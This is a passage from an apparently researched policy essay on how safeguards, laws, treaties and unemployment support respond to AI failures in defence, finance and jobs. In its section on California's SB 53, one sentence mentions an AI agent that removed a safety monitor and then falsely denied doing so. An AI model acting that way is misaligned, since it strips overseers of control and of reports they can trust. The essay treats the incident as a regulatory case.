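In defence, the fallback for an automated system is often another machine. No crew can shoot down a fast missile by hand, so a ship whose defence system fails needs cover from another ship or has to move out of range. People could more realistically take over planning and intelligence work, if officers still know how to do it without software.

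### Why spare capacity is scarce

A firm pays for spare capacity every year but may not need it for a decade. Suppose a backup system costs a bank £2 million a year and would prevent a disaster that happens about once in ten years. The disaster would cost the bank £10 million and everyone else £40 million. The backup saves the bank an average of £1 million a year, so the bank loses money by paying for it. The average saving for the bank and everyone else combined is £5 million a year, well above the cost of the backup.

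Competition and short careers also discourage companies from keeping backups. A company without a backup can charge less than rivals that have one in every year without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, a manager who stays for five years has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of leaving before one happens, and may collect a bonus for cutting the cost of the backup.

Armed forces would suffer much of the damage themselves, so their reasons for underinvesting are different. Spare crews and manual drills compete for money with new ships and missiles, which are easier to show to politicians and enemies. Manual skills can also fade unnoticed when the automated system works in every exercise. A commander could test those skills by switching the system off during an exercise, but the result that day would be worse.

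The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that defending against cyberattacks and preparing to recover from them will compete for the same technology staff and managers. The committee called for significant and sustained investment. It did not expect to prevent every disruption, but wanted the financial system to contain the damage, keep critical services running and recover.

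### Which safeguards are fast enough

A limit set in advance needs no time to act because it is already in force. The American circuit breaker for individual shares takes 15 seconds, and the market-wide one can respond almost at once because the exchanges receive a new index value every second. A kill switch takes as long as people need to agree that something is wrong. Manual fallback may take hours to organise unless trained staff are already on duty.

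| Failure | Time it leaves | What could work in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Drones firing at each other at short range | Seconds | Limits set before launch |
| Missile approaching a ship | Under a minute | Limits, and human approval if the crew has a second source of information |
| Selling spiral in shares | Minutes | Position limits and circuit breakers |
| Missile strikes exchanged over long distances | An hour or more for each response | Human approval |
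| Outage at a shared supplier | Minutes to hours before serious harm | A second supplier already connected, and manual work on urgent tasks |
| A shared model that misjudges loans | Weeks or months | Comparing results across firms, then changing the model |
| Hollowing-out | Years | Continuing to train new staff |

Human approval is least useful in the fastest clashes, where a mistake is also hardest to reverse. Combining it with automatic limits can help. Limits could hold a drone clash to a few shots while officers on both sides find out what happened. In markets, a 15-minute trading halt is long enough to check a false report about a bank, though not to find new investors for it.

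Slow failures may never trigger an emergency stop. Members of the Bank of England's consortium pointed out that related errors can spread gradually and become visible only when someone compares firms. Suppose a hundred lenders use the same model, and the share of loans that go bad rises from 2% to 2.3% at each one. No lender would switch off its model over such a small change. A regulator with figures from all hundred would see that the rise had happened everywhere at once, and could check whether the economy or the model was responsible.

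## How fast laws, agreements and public support can respond

A regulator can compare a hundred lenders' figures only if the law lets it demand them, and a legislature may take years to grant that power. Agreements between governments can take even longer, especially when rivals have to sign them.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

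Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption has a good reason, since crews have relied on such systems for decades and can't wait when missiles are approaching, but these systems also leave people the least time to correct a mistake. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to software that isn't itself a weapon, so it seems not to cover Maven, which recommends targets, although the laws of war still apply to any strikes on those targets. Because the directive is only department policy, a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

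### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections or penalties, and it did not cover the software that warns leaders of an attack.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Six days later, the United States and China said they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They agreed this quickly partly because they left the details for later. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident"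 and who would answer at each end. A stolen model and a market crash, for example, would need different officials to respond.

A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington might not have been able to tell Beijing during that time, unless OpenAI had told American officials sooner. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the absence of private companies among the reasons to doubt the plan.

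Rivals may also stop answering a channel when it is most useful. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new military working group on crisis communication first met on 2–3 November 2026, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

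President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says only that AI should always remain under human control.

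Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, confirming each attack would have required more than 1,000 approvals instead of one. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments planned to hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November.

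### An incidents agreement for machines

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more practical model. In the 1960s, the two countries' warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the agreement on 25 May 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of each other, forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and sets out signals for dangerous manoeuvres. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships or weapons either side could have, which probably made it easier to sign.

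In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on the talks that the United States and China already hold about incidents at sea. It might also include rules of behaviour, such as requiring uncrewed boats to stay 500 metres from foreign warships and broadcast a signal that nobody is on board. A captain who saw one turn sharply towards the ship would then have a reason to suspect a software fault.

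These rules would work best for behaviour that both sides can observe. A navy can measure how close a foreign drone comes, but it can't see what the drone's software will do if someone jams its radio. The other side is unlikely to reveal this, because an enemy could exploit it. The agreement couldn't stop a clash that lasted seconds, but it could make such clashes rarer and give officers a familiar way to explain one before their governments responded.

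The United States has also promoted a voluntary, legally non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Horowitz says sixty countries have endorsed it.

### Twelve years of UN talks

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November 2026, after a five-day conference in Geneva, they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" and to leave open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

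Most countries wanted more than this. The month before, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, and midway through the conference 98 states favoured a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and either could block them because the convention works by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

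The talks have still made some progress. Before the conference, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and they require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions to protect civilians.

Even if negotiations succeeded, the resulting protocol would not take effect immediately. Governments adopted the convention's ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, but it took effect only in July 1998, after enough states had accepted it. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect in 2031 and bind only the states that joined it.

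### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than economists do. The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and be able to spread widely through the companies that use them. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because it has many business users.

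Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The definition fits a fault in one powerful model that thousands of firms use, but not the 2010 Flash Crash so well, because the programs involved were simple and the danger came from how they reacted to each other. The code calls for developers to consider whether their models might collude or clash with other AI systems, but a developer can't easily test its model against every rival's. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

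The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

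OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August 2026. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting that day would have required the company to report by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed the Australian agency. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days between the breach and OpenAI's record of it.

The Medicare breach probably fell outside SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, physical injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, involving certain dangers, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. The agent that wrongly denied removing a safety monitor in October came closer to fitting this category, but the law also requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A market crash caused by many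 agents making lawful trades would fit none of the categories well.

### Britain's critical suppliers

Britain has a law for the kind of outage that hit Google's and Microsoft's customers in autumn 2026. In June 2023, Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate "critical third parties", meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024. A designated supplier must map what its services depend on, test whether it can recover from severe disruption and report serious incidents.

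The rules bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked why this was taking so long and called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Breeden (2026) replied on 1 April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Treasury had made no designations and was still gathering evidence. The EU adopted a similar law in December 2022 and named its first 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, so Britain's delay is not unusual.

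### Where the rules leave gaps

| Measure | Military use | Many AI systems acting together | Gradual job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapons, but not targeting advice or cyber weapons | Mostly reviews one weapon at a time | No |
| US–China nuclear statement | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Undecided | Possibly, if the two sides define "incident" broadly | No |
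| UN instrument | Autonomous weapons | Undecided | No |
| Autonomous Incidents Agreement (proposed) | Yes | Yes, when rival forces meet | No |
| EU AI Act | Excludes purely military systems | Partly, through the code of practice | No specific duty |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not written for armed forces | Only if a developer's model contributes to a reportable incident | No |
| UK critical suppliers regime | No | Covers a shared supplier's failure, not agents' behaviour | No |

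These measures lack protection against job loss because most of them deal with a dangerous product or an incident, whereas an industry can lose many of its jobs through thousands of lawful decisions not to hire. The United States requires many large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 New York has asked whether automation contributed, but firms don't have to report junior posts they leave unfilled.

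The gap is harder to close for interacting systems. A regulator can order a company to fix a faulty model, but if ten models that each work properly cause a crash together, there may be no faulty model to fix.

### Support for people who lose their jobs

Unemployment insurance is the fastest public support for workers. In most American states, the first payment usually arrives within about three weeks, and payments last up to 26 weeks, typically at less than half the old wage. The insurance also protects other jobs, because people who receive it keep spending in local shops.

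However, it misses much of the damage seen so far. American and French firms seem to have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. Claimants need a recent record of work, so graduates who have never been hired usually get nothing.

Unemployment insurance can also fail a town that loses its main industry. States can pay for extra weeks when unemployment is high, but the usual test is based on the statewide rate. If 5,000 people lose their jobs in a state with 3 million workers, that rate rises by less than 0.2 percentage points, even if the town's economy has collapsed.

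Retraining takes longer than unemployment benefits last. If an insurance clerk starts a two-year nursing course on the day she loses her job, and her benefits run out after six months, she has no income for the last 18 months. The American programme Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was meant to cover this gap for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers or their representatives petitioned the Labor Department, which had 40 days to decide. If it approved the petition, the programme paid for training and could extend income support to about two and a half years.

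Evaluations of TAA have produced conflicting results. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet's official evaluation, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Participants worked and earned less at first, as expected of people in training, but still earned somewhat less in the fourth year. D'Amico and Schochet concluded that the programme cost society more than it returned.

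Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found a more favourable result. Some officials who decided petitions were more lenient than others, so similar workers got different decisions partly by chance. Hyman used this to separate the effect of TAA from differences between the workers. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. By then, they were no longer earning more each year.

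Hyman followed workers for longer, and his method better accounts for the possibility that people with poor prospects were more likely to enrol. His results suggest that retraining can work, but that a government that judges it after two or three years will see mostly costs. The fading gains also suggest that some people will need to train again, perhaps sooner if AI keeps changing which skills employers want.

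Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached too few people to protect whole towns. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in places exposed to Chinese imports, disability payments rose far more than TAA payments. Workers who lost jobs to automation alone didn't qualify, and the government's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed on 1 July 2022.

Wage insurance might help faster. Under one part of TAA, workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. This could suit former call-centre workers who take similar jobs at lower pay, although it wouldn't create jobs in a town that has none.

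Governments can act much faster in an obvious emergency. The United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, and two weeks later Trump signed a law adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Many people still waited weeks for payment because state offices couldn't keep up with the claims. With hollowing-out, there might never be a day when everyone agrees that an emergency has begun.

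### Whether to regulate before the evidence is clear

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, thinks officials should understand and test AI before writing formal rules for it. The Treasury Committee argued in January 2026 that British authorities were taking a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. Breeden rejected that description in her April letter, citing the Bank's general principles for managing the risks of banks' models, its regular surveys and its work on herding among trading agents. She also wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could rise quickly.

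Bailey's caution has some support from history. China's short-lived circuit breaker of 2016 seemed to make investors sell faster, a problem that better testing might have exposed. Rules for AI agents could fail in the same way, and a rule written for today's agents might not suit the next generation.

The main reason to start early is that rules take time. Suppose regulators need two years to write a rule and firms need another year to comply, while the share of firms with largely unsupervised agents doubles every year. If regulators start when the share is 2%, it will be 16% when the rule takes effect. If they wait until the share is 10%, it will reach 80%. These growth figures are invented, but the Bank surveys firms only every two years, so it could miss the start of such a rise unless its other monitoring detected it.

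The two sides are closer than "wait and see" suggests. The committee asked for stress tests designed for AI, and Bailey also wants to start with testing. Breeden agreed that such tests were valuable, but she offered to include AI scenarios in the Bank's existing exercises, without promising a separate test. The two sides disagree more clearly about speed, especially over the critical suppliers. Parliament granted the power over them in 2023, and the outages have already shown the danger.

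Regulators can adopt some measures sooner than others. Naming critical suppliers and requiring incident reports would be useful however AI develops, and governments could reverse either step at modest cost. Detailed limits on how AI agents trade need more testing first, because a badly chosen limit could speed up a crash.
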